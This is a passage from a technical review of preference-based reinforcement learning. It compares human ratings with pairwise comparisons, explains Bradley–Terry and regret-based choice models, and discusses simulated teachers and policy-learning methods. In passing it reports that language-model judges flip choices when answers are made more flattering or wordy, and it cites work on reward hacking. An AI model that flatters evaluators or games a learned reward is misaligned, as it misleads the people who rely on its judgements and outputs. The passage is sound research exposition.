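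The experts used the scale very differently from one another, although they could look at reference paintings for each level at any time. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. They agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's $W$, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. All five experts gave the same answer for 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly, but for 28.7% when the researchers inferred the answers from the scores. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, since the experts had already seen every painting once before they compared them.

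The comparisons took 108 hours of expert time and the scores took 7, mainly because there were far more pairs than paintings. The median judgement took 21 to 28 seconds per pair, depending on the expert, and 12 to 46 seconds per painting. The extra time may not have been well spent. One expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons, while three experts' scores correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. On average, one expert spent about seven hours comparing, whereas three experts together needed less than an hour and a half to score. However, fewer pairs would probably have been enough. When the researchers used a language model's judgements in place of the experts', the ranking stopped improving well before 612 pairs.

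*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of seeing two items side by side from the effect of giving a comparison as the answer. Eighteen professional translators judged machine translations in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations shown side by side, and choosing the better of two. Three translators judged each text. For translations from English to German, their agreement was 0.23 with single translations, 0.36 with side-by-side marking and 0.24 with simple choices, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement improved mainly when translators saw both translations and still examined each in detail. Choosing the better one cost about a third less than marking single translations, by the researchers' estimate, but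 was worse at picking up subtle differences.

### Experiments with learning agents

Studies of people watching agents are more relevant here than studies of people judging still images such as circles and paintings. In the user study in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, 20 people spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and the only ratings were good and bad. People gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparing more demanding. In one task, agents trained on the ratings did about as well as agents trained on the comparisons, and in another they did better.

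This is evidence against the claim that comparing is always easier, but labelling a clip good or bad avoids most of the difficulty of a numerical scale. People also judged more clips per minute when comparing them (about 17) than when labelling them (about 14), because each comparison includes two clips. In a separate test, one of the paper's authors rated clips on scales of two to eight levels. Agents learned better with three to seven levels than with two or eight, which fits the idea that fine distinctions are hard to make consistently.

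*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) let people choose their own rating scale. Eight participants each rated 100 robot clips in one or two tasks, using between 4 and 12 levels. They reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The method uses only the order of the ratings, so the steps between levels don't have to be equal. Agents trained on these ratings did nearly as well as agents trained on simulated ratings.

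The participants didn't make any comparisons, so we can't tell from the study which method they would have found easier. In the study's six simulated tasks, ratings matched or beat three comparison-based methods given the same number of answers. But a program produced that feedback from the true reward, so the simulation leaves out the main problem that comparisons are supposed to solve, which is that people's standards can change partway through rating. Limited testing with people is common in the field. According to a review cited in the paper, researchers tested fewer than half of the PbRL algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves.

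### How little a comparison contains

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one *bit* of information, and it carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely beforehand and the answer is always correct. If the answer is wrong with probability $p$, the information falls to

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At the error rates Shah and colleagues measured, comparing two circles gives 0.67 bits of information, comparing two ages gives 0.44 bits, and comparing spelling mistakes gives only 0.03 bits.

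Suppose a person wants to rank eight runs of the cup robot from best to worst. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ possible orders. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ of them, so she may need at least 16. A simple procedure comes close to this limit:

- Compare the runs in four pairs, which takes 4 answers.
- Merge the pairs into two ranked groups of four, which takes at most 3 answers per group.
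- Merge the two groups, which takes at most 7 answers.

The total is at most 17 comparisons, whereas judging every possible pair would take 28. Scoring the runs would take only eight answers, provided she used the scale consistently and gave no two runs the same score.

Mistakes increase the number of comparisons needed. If she gets 13% of pairs wrong, as the workers did when comparing ages, she has only about a 9% chance of answering all 17 questions correctly. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 45% if the mistakes are independent, but it takes 51 answers.

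Comparing groups of clips instead of pairs can get more from each answer. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows many clips of a robot at once and lets the user choose the better group. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this tool and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each. The group tool produced 86.7% more preferences, with an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise tool. It also led to a better agent in seven of the ten sessions, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The users still found pairs easier to work with.

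### Long or similar runs

Comparisons are hardest when the two runs are long or nearly the same. Song and colleagues found that translators comparing two translations side by side agreed most on the shortest passages, perhaps because they had less to keep in mind. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating when the task was to make an agent run as fast as possible, mainly because the clips looked similar. This is awkward for PbRL because an improving agent produces more and more runs of similar quality.

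A judge who has to choose between two equally good options may also choose for an irrelevant reason. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, showed this in language models, which now often replace people as judges of other models' answers. The researchers rewrote rejected answers to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the judges' pairwise choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by their scores. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores at least 84% of the time but declared a tie in at most 7.3% of comparisons. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly found that language models' inconsistent choices between essays were concentrated in pairs of similar quality. Both results are relevant when a language model supplies the preferences, but neither shows that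 people make the same mistakes.

### How much better

A comparison also doesn't measure how much better the preferred option is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this can make it impossible to find the best language model, however many comparisons one collects. Suppose one version of a model corrects a dangerous medical error, while another improves the style of two harmless answers. The second version wins more comparisons, but most people would rather have the first. The same problem arose in the cancer simulation, where a dose could win nine out of ten comparisons even if it killed the patient in the tenth.

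Repeating the question doesn't necessarily show how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without the medical error, or one without an obvious spelling mistake, so the two improvements look equally important.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers thought this took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Models trained on the amounts did better on benchmarks of human preference than models trained on the choices alone. This method still shows two answers together, but it brings back a numerical scale. To allow for different spending habits, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation.

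According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers of language models usually train on rankings and may keep ratings as additional data. They usually collect the rankings on a graded scale. Song and colleagues, for instance, let translators say that one translation was better or much better than the other, or that the two were about the same. A choice among five answers can carry up to 2.3 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two.

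### Combining and choosing

Scores and comparisons can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Zhao, Lin and colleagues used comparisons to put the paintings in order and a few scores to set the scale. For each aspect of each category, they chose up to six paintings on whose scores the experts largely agreed, and held those paintings close to their average scores while fitting the rest to the comparisons. The results from two statistical methods differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 points without this constraint. In robotics, Wirth and colleagues point to experiments by Kupcsik and colleagues, who taught a robot to hand over objects, as a sign that combining scores and comparisons improves learning. They also say that working out how best to combine them will take more experiments with people.

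Comparisons are a better choice than scores when judges use the scale differently from one another, when their scoring drifts over time, or when only the order of the options matters. They work best with short runs that differ visibly. If the runs involve conflicting goals or rare but serious failures, the judge should also say how strong each preference is.

Ratings suit large collections of runs, especially if a few levels have a clear meaning, such as "spilled", "arrived late" and "arrived on time". They are also necessary for deciding whether a behaviour is good enough, because one of two terrible runs will still win a comparison. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* suggests starting with ratings to separate good behaviour from bad quickly, then refining the result with comparisons.

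For a new task, Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial that collects scores and comparisons for items whose true values are known, then measures the errors in each. This is easy for circles, but nobody knows the true values for most of the behaviour that PbRL is meant for. In those cases, a trial can still measure how long people take, how often they agree with each other, and whether they give the same answer when they see the same runs again.

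## Inferring a reward from comparisons

An algorithm that learns a reward from answers such as "run A is better than run B" first assumes a choice model, which gives the probability of each answer for any set of rewards. It then searches for the rewards that make the recorded answers most likely.

### Noiseless, linear and logistic choice

Novoseller and colleagues describe three choice models that depend only on the difference between two returns, $\Delta = R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)$:

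- In the *noiseless* model, the person always picks the run with the higher return.
- In the *linear* model, she prefers $\tau_1$ with probability $\tfrac12 + c\Delta$, where $c$ is a positive constant.
- In the *logistic* model, she prefers $\tau_1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$, where the *temperature* $T$ sets how noisy her answers are.

Suppose run A has a return of 2 and run B has a return of 1. Under the logistic model with a temperature of 1, the probability that A is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so about one answer in four favors B. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-10}) \approx 0.99995$, so about one answer in 22,000 favors B.

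The linear model is convenient in proofs but fails for large differences. With $c = 0.2$, it gives a probability of 0.7 for a difference of 1 and an impossible 1.1 for a difference of 3. Most of the field uses the logistic model, which always stays between 0 and 1. It is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In the same way, the gap between two clips' learned rewards predicts how often people choose one over the other.

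### Fitting the reward

Suppose ten people compare A with B, and eight choose A. If each chooses A with probability $p$, the probability of these particular answers is $p^8(1-p)^2$, which is highest at $p = 0.8$. In the logistic model at temperature 1, this means that A's return is higher than B's by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$.

With many pairs, the algorithm does the same for all of them at once. It writes each return as a sum of unknown step rewards $\hat r(s,a)$ and looks for the $\hat r$ that gives the whole set of answers the highest probability, called the likelihood. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood, known as the cross-entropy loss:

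$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{i}\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\text{preferred}_i)-\hat R(\text{rejected}_i))}}.$$

The search can start with every reward at 0, which makes each prediction 0.5 and the average loss $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. For each answer, the algorithm raises the rewards of the steps in the preferred run and lowers those in the rejected one. The correction is proportional to the probability that the current rewards give to the opposite answer, so an answer predicted with probability 0.5 causes five times the correction of one predicted with probability 0.9. A tie counts as half an answer in each direction.

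The function $\hat r$ can be a table with one entry for each action in each state, a weighted sum of features that a designer chose, or a neural network. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues found that weighted sums were the most common. They also list methods that don't use a choice probability, such as one that requires the preferred return to exceed the rejected return by at least 1 and penalises any shortfall.

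If all ten people choose A, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difference in return grows, so maximum likelihood gives no finite best estimate. Christiano and colleagues therefore penalise large network weights and use held-out comparisons to tune the penalty. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. As a result, one careless click adds at most 3 to the loss, instead of about 10 when the returns differ by 10.

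### What the answers leave open

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves preferences unchanged only if the runs are equally long. Suppose the cup robot's fast run ends in a spill after one step, with a return of −1, while its slow run lasts three steps and has a return of 6. Adding 5 to every step changes the returns to 4 and 21, so the difference grows from 7 to 17. In principle, comparisons between runs of different lengths can therefore reveal the constant.

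Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between equally long clips, but it can change the best policy when a task can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a maze in which every step has a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal. Adding 2 makes each reward +1, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever. Many researchers avoid this by making every run last equally long. It also helps to treat a clip that ends early as continuing with steps whose reward is exactly 0, because a shift in the other rewards then changes the total for some clips more than others.

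An algorithm also can't separate the scale of the rewards from the noise using the answers alone. The logistic formula contains only the ratio $\Delta/T$, so a difference of 1 at temperature 1 and a difference of 10 at temperature 10 both give a probability of 0.73. A careful person with a mild preference can produce the same data as a careless person with a strong one. The algorithm has to fix either the scale or the noise by assumption, usually by setting the temperature to 1 or giving the learned rewards a standard spread. The choice doesn't affect which policy is best, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies, but it matters when someone wants to add the learned reward to another reward or compare how strongly two people feel.

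Ratios between reward differences can be recovered only because people make mistakes. Knox and colleagues show this in the same paper with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win $w$ or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if $w$ is above 10. A judge who compares outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss whether $w$ is 9 or 11, so her answers can't show whether to gamble.

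A judge who follows the logistic model at temperature 10 prefers the safe result to the loss 73% of the time. She prefers the win to the safe result 71% of the time if $w$ is 9, and 75% if it is 11. Several thousand answers would be enough to distinguish these two values of $w$. So the sizes in a learned reward come from how often people contradict themselves or each other. If people make errors for reasons other than a small difference in return, the sizes will be wrong.

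### Which step gets the credit

Credit assignment is easiest when two runs share most of their steps. Suppose the robot walks slowly to the middle of the room in both runs, then walks slowly to the table in run A and quickly in run B, without spilling. The rewards for the steps at the door and the table appear in both returns and cancel. If people prefer B 73% of the time, the reward for walking quickly from the middle must be 1 higher than for walking slowly from there.

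Now suppose the robot hurries throughout in run C, again without a spill, and people prefer C to A 88% of the time. The returns differ by 2, but this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the difference belongs to each stretch. It could be 1 for each, 2 for the door and 0 for the middle, or 3 and −1. The comparison between A and B already put the middle at 1, so the door must also be 1. The 10 points for setting the cup down cancel in all these pairs, so only comparisons with runs that never reach the table provide information about them.

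Novoseller and colleagues generalise this by recording each run as a list of counts, one for each action in each state. The choice model uses only the difference between the two lists. When the differences don't determine the reward, the result depends on other assumptions, such as the probability distribution over possible rewards that Novoseller and colleagues use. A penalty on large rewards splits the credit evenly between A and C. A reward function that depends only on walking speed also splits it evenly, which would be a mistake if people minded haste only near the table.

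Some methods avoid assigning credit to individual steps by scoring whole runs, or by asking for preferences between states, which leaves the person to work out the long-term consequences. Wirth and colleagues warn that methods that do assign credit to steps require the person to judge by things in the recorded state. If she dislikes splashes that the robot's sensors can't detect, the algorithm will attribute her preference to whatever the robot did record at the time.

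People can also give reasons for their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they select reasons for each preference from a fixed set of labels, and the reward model learns to predict both the preferences and the reasons. This can help distinguish runs that differ in several ways, although a reason still doesn't identify a particular step.

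### Summed reward or regret

All of this assumes people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues argue that they don't. They describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip stops. In the other, the fast-moving car is about to crash but escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it contains no collision, yet most people would probably prefer the second.

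Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which each choice falls short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best possible value from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and then acting as well as possible. The logistic formula now uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in return, and the person tends to prefer the clip with less regret.

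The summed-reward and regret models make opposite predictions about a robot that hurries with a cup and, by luck, spills nothing. Walking quickly from the door is worth 5.4, compared with 6 for walking slowly, and from the middle the values are 7 and 8. A robot that hurries throughout therefore has a regret of 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, even if it spills nothing. The lucky run has a return of 8, compared with 6 for the slow run. At temperature 1, the summed-reward model predicts that people prefer the quick run with probability 0.88, whereas the regret model predicts that they prefer the slow run with probability 0.83.

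Regret and summed reward give identical predictions in a deterministic task if both runs start in the same state and continue to the end. This is one reason *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* simulates comparisons of whole runs instead of clips.

To test the accounts on people, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game about driving a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost $1 or $2 for each move, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The workers learned these values and drove the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

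On answers held back for testing, the average loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These losses mean that the models typically assigned probabilities of 54% and 57%, respectively, to the answer a person actually gave. The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

Knox and colleagues also fitted new rewards to the answers, without using the true rewards. With about 180 answers or more, both models led to near-optimal policies. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model did so more often. The test favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help it. Without that batch, its policies were worse than choosing actions at random.

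They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, even if the person never makes a mistake. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked clips show the best actions in every state. Comparisons based on summed reward don't always identify the best policies, as the maze and the gamble show.

Nothing in the delivery game was random, so the experiment doesn't show that people ignore luck. In such a game, regret equals the best value at the start of a clip minus the sum of the rewards collected and the best value at its end. People may just have added what the van had gained to what it could still gain. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a choice model of this kind, due to Marklund and Van Roy, in which people judge a clip by its summed reward plus the value of its last state. Under this model,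 people would again prefer the lucky quick robot.

Regret also requires a person to know what the best action would have been, but Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) argue in *SP3O* that she may not know the best policy. Their model adds a clip's rewards to the future rewards she expects if the agent keeps behaving as it has, which she can extrapolate from what she sees.

In *Residual Reward Models*, some volunteers chose clips with lower returns because they disliked clumsy movement. This is further evidence against the idea that people judge clips by summed reward, but it doesn't clearly show that they judge by regret. The reward used to score the clips may just have left something out.

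### What happens if the choice model is wrong

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but an algorithm treats their answers as comparisons of summed reward. The algorithm then learns the negative of regret, known as the optimal advantage. For the cup robot, the optimal advantage is 0 for walking slowly anywhere, −0.6 for walking quickly from the door and −1 for walking quickly from the middle.

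An agent that maximises these numbers walks slowly, which is correct. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), which treats summed reward and regret as the two mainstream models, relies on this result to recover the best policy from regret-based answers. The mistake can still cause trouble when a task can end early, because the undetermined constant can again make the agent avoid finishing it. It can also cause trouble when the environment changes, because the numbers apply only to the environment in which people gave their answers. If the robot gets a cup with a lid, walking quickly becomes the better choice, but the learned numbers still penalise it. The original rewards of −2 and −1 would lead to the right policy in both cases.

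It may also be possible to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret moved their answers toward the quantity shown, but this method requires knowing the true reward. Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked, with ten people in each group.

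When the participants then judged clips from a different game, training in summed reward still had an effect, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue was the reason, since regret is harder to calculate. In the original game, people trained in summed reward gave answers that agreed more closely with that model, but the rewards learned from those answers were comparatively poor. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some choice models and settings but not others.

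### Simulated teachers

Testing an algorithm with people is slow, so researchers usually have a program answer from a known reward. Early tests mostly used a program that never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, offered a benchmark with six simulated teachers:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher summed reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the logistic model at temperature 1 |
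| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer but reverses it 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips have a summed reward below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two sums are close |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps, by a factor of 0.9 per step |

Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms of the time. Both learned fairly well from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers, which give wrong answers. On a simulated four-legged robot, skipped questions and ties were more useful than the oracle's perfect answers. This may be because the oracle picks a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the algorithm then learns to exaggerate the difference between their rewards.

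Researchers still use this kind of noise. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, alters 16% or 28% of its simulated answers, following the B-Pref scheme.

### Errors that depend on the clips

The mistake teacher is equally likely to be wrong about any pair, but a person is more likely to be wrong when two clips look alike or the important detail is hard to see. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) models this by making the probability of a reversed answer, $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$, depend on the pair. In some versions of the model, errors occur on pairs of similar clips, pairs that differ greatly in the forces at the robot's joints, or pairs for which the learned reward predicts nearly equal returns.

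One experiment used RIME, a method designed to filter out errors, to train three simulated robots with 10% to 40% of the comparison answers wrong. RIME treats answers that agree with the current learned reward as reliable and surprising ones as suspect. This works for random errors, many of which are surprising, but less well for errors on close pairs, where neither answer is surprising.

When 10% of answers were wrong, errors that depended on the clips hurt performance more than random errors in 83% of cases. On a simulated running robot with 40% of answers wrong, the average return was 309 when the errors were random and 2 when they fell on the pairs with the closest predicted returns. In 94% of cases on this robot, RIME was not the best method, even though the alternatives had no mechanism for handling errors.

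The pattern does not hold for every task. On a walking robot, also with 40% of answers wrong, the average return was 360 when the errors were on similar clips and 120 when they were random. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly identical clips barely distorts the reward. Results also varied widely between the five runs behind each average.

In an extreme case, the teacher in a pole-balancing task was a small vision-language model, which can judge images. It got 46% of its answers wrong, close to guessing. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of answers was wrong at random, because most of the model's errors involved similar images. The share of wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do. Li, Kethireddy and Das leave studies with people to future work, so it remains unclear which of these patterns human errors follow. The pattern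 that places errors where the learned reward's predictions are closest is probably too pessimistic, since a person doesn't know where those are.

### Incomparable outcomes

People sometimes leave a comparison unanswered because they can't rank the two runs, not because they made an error or find the runs equally good. In the carpet example, a person couldn't rank a fast run that loses a few drops against a slow run that loses none. Suppose the slow run becomes one second faster. If the two runs had been equally good, she should now prefer the slow one, but she may well still be unable to choose. Recording her answer as a tie would therefore be wrong, because the algorithm would treat the two returns as equal.

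Christiano and colleagues drop such pairs from the data, as Knox and colleagues do with answers of "can't tell" in the delivery game. This avoids recording a false tie, but the reward function still ranks the two runs because it assigns a number to every run. The ranking then depends on a trade-off between speed and spills inferred from other comparisons. As Wirth and colleagues point out, a single numerical scale is guaranteed to exist only if there are no incomparable pairs. An algorithm could record the pairs people declined to rank and flag decisions that depend on them, but the standard loss can't represent this information.

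### Disagreement between people

The standard method also pools everyone's answers as if they came from one noisy person. Suppose 70% of people firmly prefer quick runs and 30% firmly prefer slow ones. The logistic model at temperature 1 fits a reward difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in favour of the quick runs, as it would for one person who mildly prefers quick runs but chooses slow ones 30% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, the fitted difference is 0, the same as if everyone were indifferent.

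Answers pooled from several people may not fit on a single scale. Suppose one person ranks three runs A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting reward function gives all three runs the same return, though nobody considers them equal.

People may also answer a different question from the one the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They also cite evidence that people differ in how they interpret the same instructions for judging language models.

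Fitting a separate reward to each person avoids averaging their opinions, but leaves fewer answers for fitting each reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* proposes a compromise in which a set of representative rewards is learned from many users, each of whom gives only a little feedback. The users are simulated, so the tests show whether the method can recover preference differences built into the data, but not how many distinct rewards a real group of people would need.

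## Turning comparisons into a policy

A learned reward ranks runs, but the robot still needs a policy, a rule for choosing its actions. Wirth and colleagues distinguish three ways to learn a policy from comparisons. An algorithm can search among whole policies, learn which action is preferred in each state, or fit a reward and then optimise it. Most recent methods fit a reward, largely because the other two need many comparisons or a lot of prior knowledge.

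### Searching among whole policies

Wilson and colleagues assume that the person has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like it. They describe each candidate policy by a list of numbers $\theta$, with between 12 and 100 numbers in their tests. For a clip $\xi$, the distance $d(\xi,\theta)$ measures how much the clip differs, on average, from what policy $\theta$ would do from the same starting state. It adds up the differences in states and actions at every step. The probability that the person prefers $\xi_1$ to $\xi_2$ is then

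$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_2,\theta)-d(\xi_1,\theta)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise.

The algorithm starts with a broad probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it after every answer. Suppose the cup robot has only two candidate policies, "always walk slowly" and "always walk quickly", and both are equally likely. Suppose also that nothing spills, a slow run and a quick run are a distance of 2 apart, and $\sigma$ is 1. If the person picks the slow run, the probability of that answer was $\Phi(2) \approx 0.98$ under the slow policy and $\Phi(-2) \approx 0.02$ under the quick one. This single answer raises the probability of the slow policy from 50% to 98%. With 100 numbers to estimate, an exact calculation is infeasible, so the algorithm draws many sample policies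 from the distribution and returns the most probable one.

This method found the target policy in all four simulated tasks, which included balancing a pole on a cart and riding a bicycle. But the answers came from a program that used the same distance measure the algorithm assumed. With a real person, the distance measure is the weak point, because two equally good runs can be far apart, such as when a robot can walk around either side of a sofa. Wirth and colleagues warn that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many tasks and requires a lot of knowledge of the problem. The method also needs a simulator that can start a clip from any chosen state.

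Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, use an evolutionary search that needs no distance measure. It repeatedly generates a batch of policies, keeps the best few (three of seven in their experiments) and generates the next batch near them. Choosing which policies to keep requires knowing which are better, but not by how much, so comparisons are enough. One policy counts as better than another if its runs win more often than they lose against the other's.

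Policy A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A, so the algorithm ranks policies by how many others each one beats. It keeps comparing runs until it can name the best three with a chosen level of confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound behind the procedure, it takes about 185 independent comparisons to establish with 95% confidence that a policy that wins 60% of the time is better than its rival. Wirth and colleagues point out that comparisons between one pair of policies can't be reused for the next pair.

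A policy can also win most of its comparisons and still have a low value. Suppose a person always prefers the run with the higher return. In the cup example, the policy of hurrying throughout then wins at least 64% of its comparisons against each of the other three deterministic policies, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other. But its value of 4.6 is the lowest of the four. The comparisons don't show this because they don't record how bad a spill is.

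Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested their algorithm on the simulated cancer treatment, using the same rule for comparing courses of treatment as Cheng and colleagues had used. This time the competing methods included some trained on numerical rewards, among them an otherwise identical evolutionary search that used reward values. They evaluated every learned policy on 300 simulated patients and repeated the training 100 times. No other method did better than theirs on tumour size, toxicity and death rate together. A standard reward-based method learned fastest, but the preference-based methods kept more patients alive when training was limited to fewer than 4,000 simulated treatments.

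The researchers then made the simulated disease less deadly, because the algorithm learns little from two courses of treatment that both end in death and so can't be ranked. Here the preference-based methods had the best survival rates of all those tested, but their total reward was no better than that of constant or random dosing. Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that the reward values did not express the real objective. That is a fair reading if survival comes first, as it does in the comparison rule. But the preferences, like the rewards, came from a rule, and no doctor would have compared the results of the 10,000 simulated treatments each method was allowed in training.

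### Learning which action is preferred

Preference-based policy iteration, the method that Cheng and colleagues used for the cancer simulation, doesn't compare whole policies. It learns to predict which of two actions is better in a given state. In the version that Wirth and colleagues describe, the algorithm trains a separate classifier for every pair of actions. Each classifier takes a state as input and votes for one of its two actions, and the policy chooses the action with the most votes:

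$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{a'\neq a} C(a\succ a'\mid s).$$

Here $C(a \succ a' \mid s)$ is 1 if the classifier for that pair votes for $a$, and 0 otherwise. The cancer simulation has four doses, so there are six classifiers. If a dose of 0.7 wins against 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 in some state, it gets three votes and the patient receives it.

The policy follows directly from the votes, and the classifiers can generalise to states where nobody has compared actions. But starting runs with both actions from the same state requires a simulator. With four doses and 1,000 states, making ten comparisons for each pair of doses in each state would take 60,000 comparisons in a single round. The results also depend on what the current policy does after the action, so an improved policy needs new comparisons.

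Wirth and Fürnkranz later reduced the number of comparisons by extracting several action preferences from each pair of runs. When both runs pass through the same state and take different actions there, the algorithm assigns some of the credit for the outcome to that choice. One version assumes that every step contributes equally to the return, which is false in many tasks. In the cup example, setting the cup down contributes far more than any stretch of walking.

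Counting wins causes trouble here as well, because it again ignores how bad a spill is.

### Learning a reward and then optimising it

A learned reward can avoid this mistake, provided the answers contain enough information to estimate how much worse a spill is. The algorithm then averages the estimated returns instead of counting wins. The main practical advantage of a learned reward is that it can score any number of new runs without asking anyone. However, it adds a second source of error, because the best policy for the learned reward may not be the best policy for the person.

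Akrour and colleagues began this line of work in 2011 with robot swarms. Their algorithm groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run as a list $u$ of the share of time spent in each cluster. The run's estimated return is a weighted sum $\langle w,u\rangle$. The algorithm chooses weights that give each run the expert preferred a higher estimated return, by a margin, than the run it was compared with. An evolutionary search then looks for a policy with a high estimated return. Nobody has to design the clusters, but a cluster that no run has visited gets a weight of 0, so the estimated return doesn't reward visiting it. The 2011 version added a bonus for behaviour unlike earlier demonstrations.

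In the 2012 version, *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues replaced this bonus with a more principled way of choosing demonstrations, described below. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning on the cancer simulation, now lasting 12 months, and on a task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. *APRIL* needed 15 rounds for each task. Inverse reinforcement learning needed two for the first and about seven for the second, but it started with an expert's demonstration of the task, whereas *APRIL* received only one yes-or-no answer per round. A program gave these answers using a fixed measure of success, such as the sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of treatment.

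In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) added a model of the user's mistakes. In this version of the linear choice model, the user is always right if two runs differ in value by more than some threshold. Below the threshold, the chance of a mistake grows linearly as the difference shrinks. The algorithm doesn't know the threshold, so it averages over all values up to a maximum $M$. It needed two answers on average to balance a pole, and 15 to ride a simulated bicycle when there was little noise. To teach a small humanoid robot called Nao to reach a target position, such as a raised hand, it needed 10 answers with 13 possible states and 24 answers with 20 states.

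The researchers also varied how reliable the simulated user was and how reliable the algorithm assumed the user to be. When the algorithm underestimated the user's reliability, it learned more slowly, so it kept showing the user poor runs that were hard to tell apart, and the user made more mistakes.

All these methods relied on a small problem, a compact description of each run, or both. Many also needed a model of the environment. *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) introduced an algorithm that doesn't need such a model for tasks with continuous states and actions. The algorithm limits how much the policy can change in each update, so the policy stays random for longer and produces more varied runs for the person to compare.

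### The loop of Christiano and colleagues
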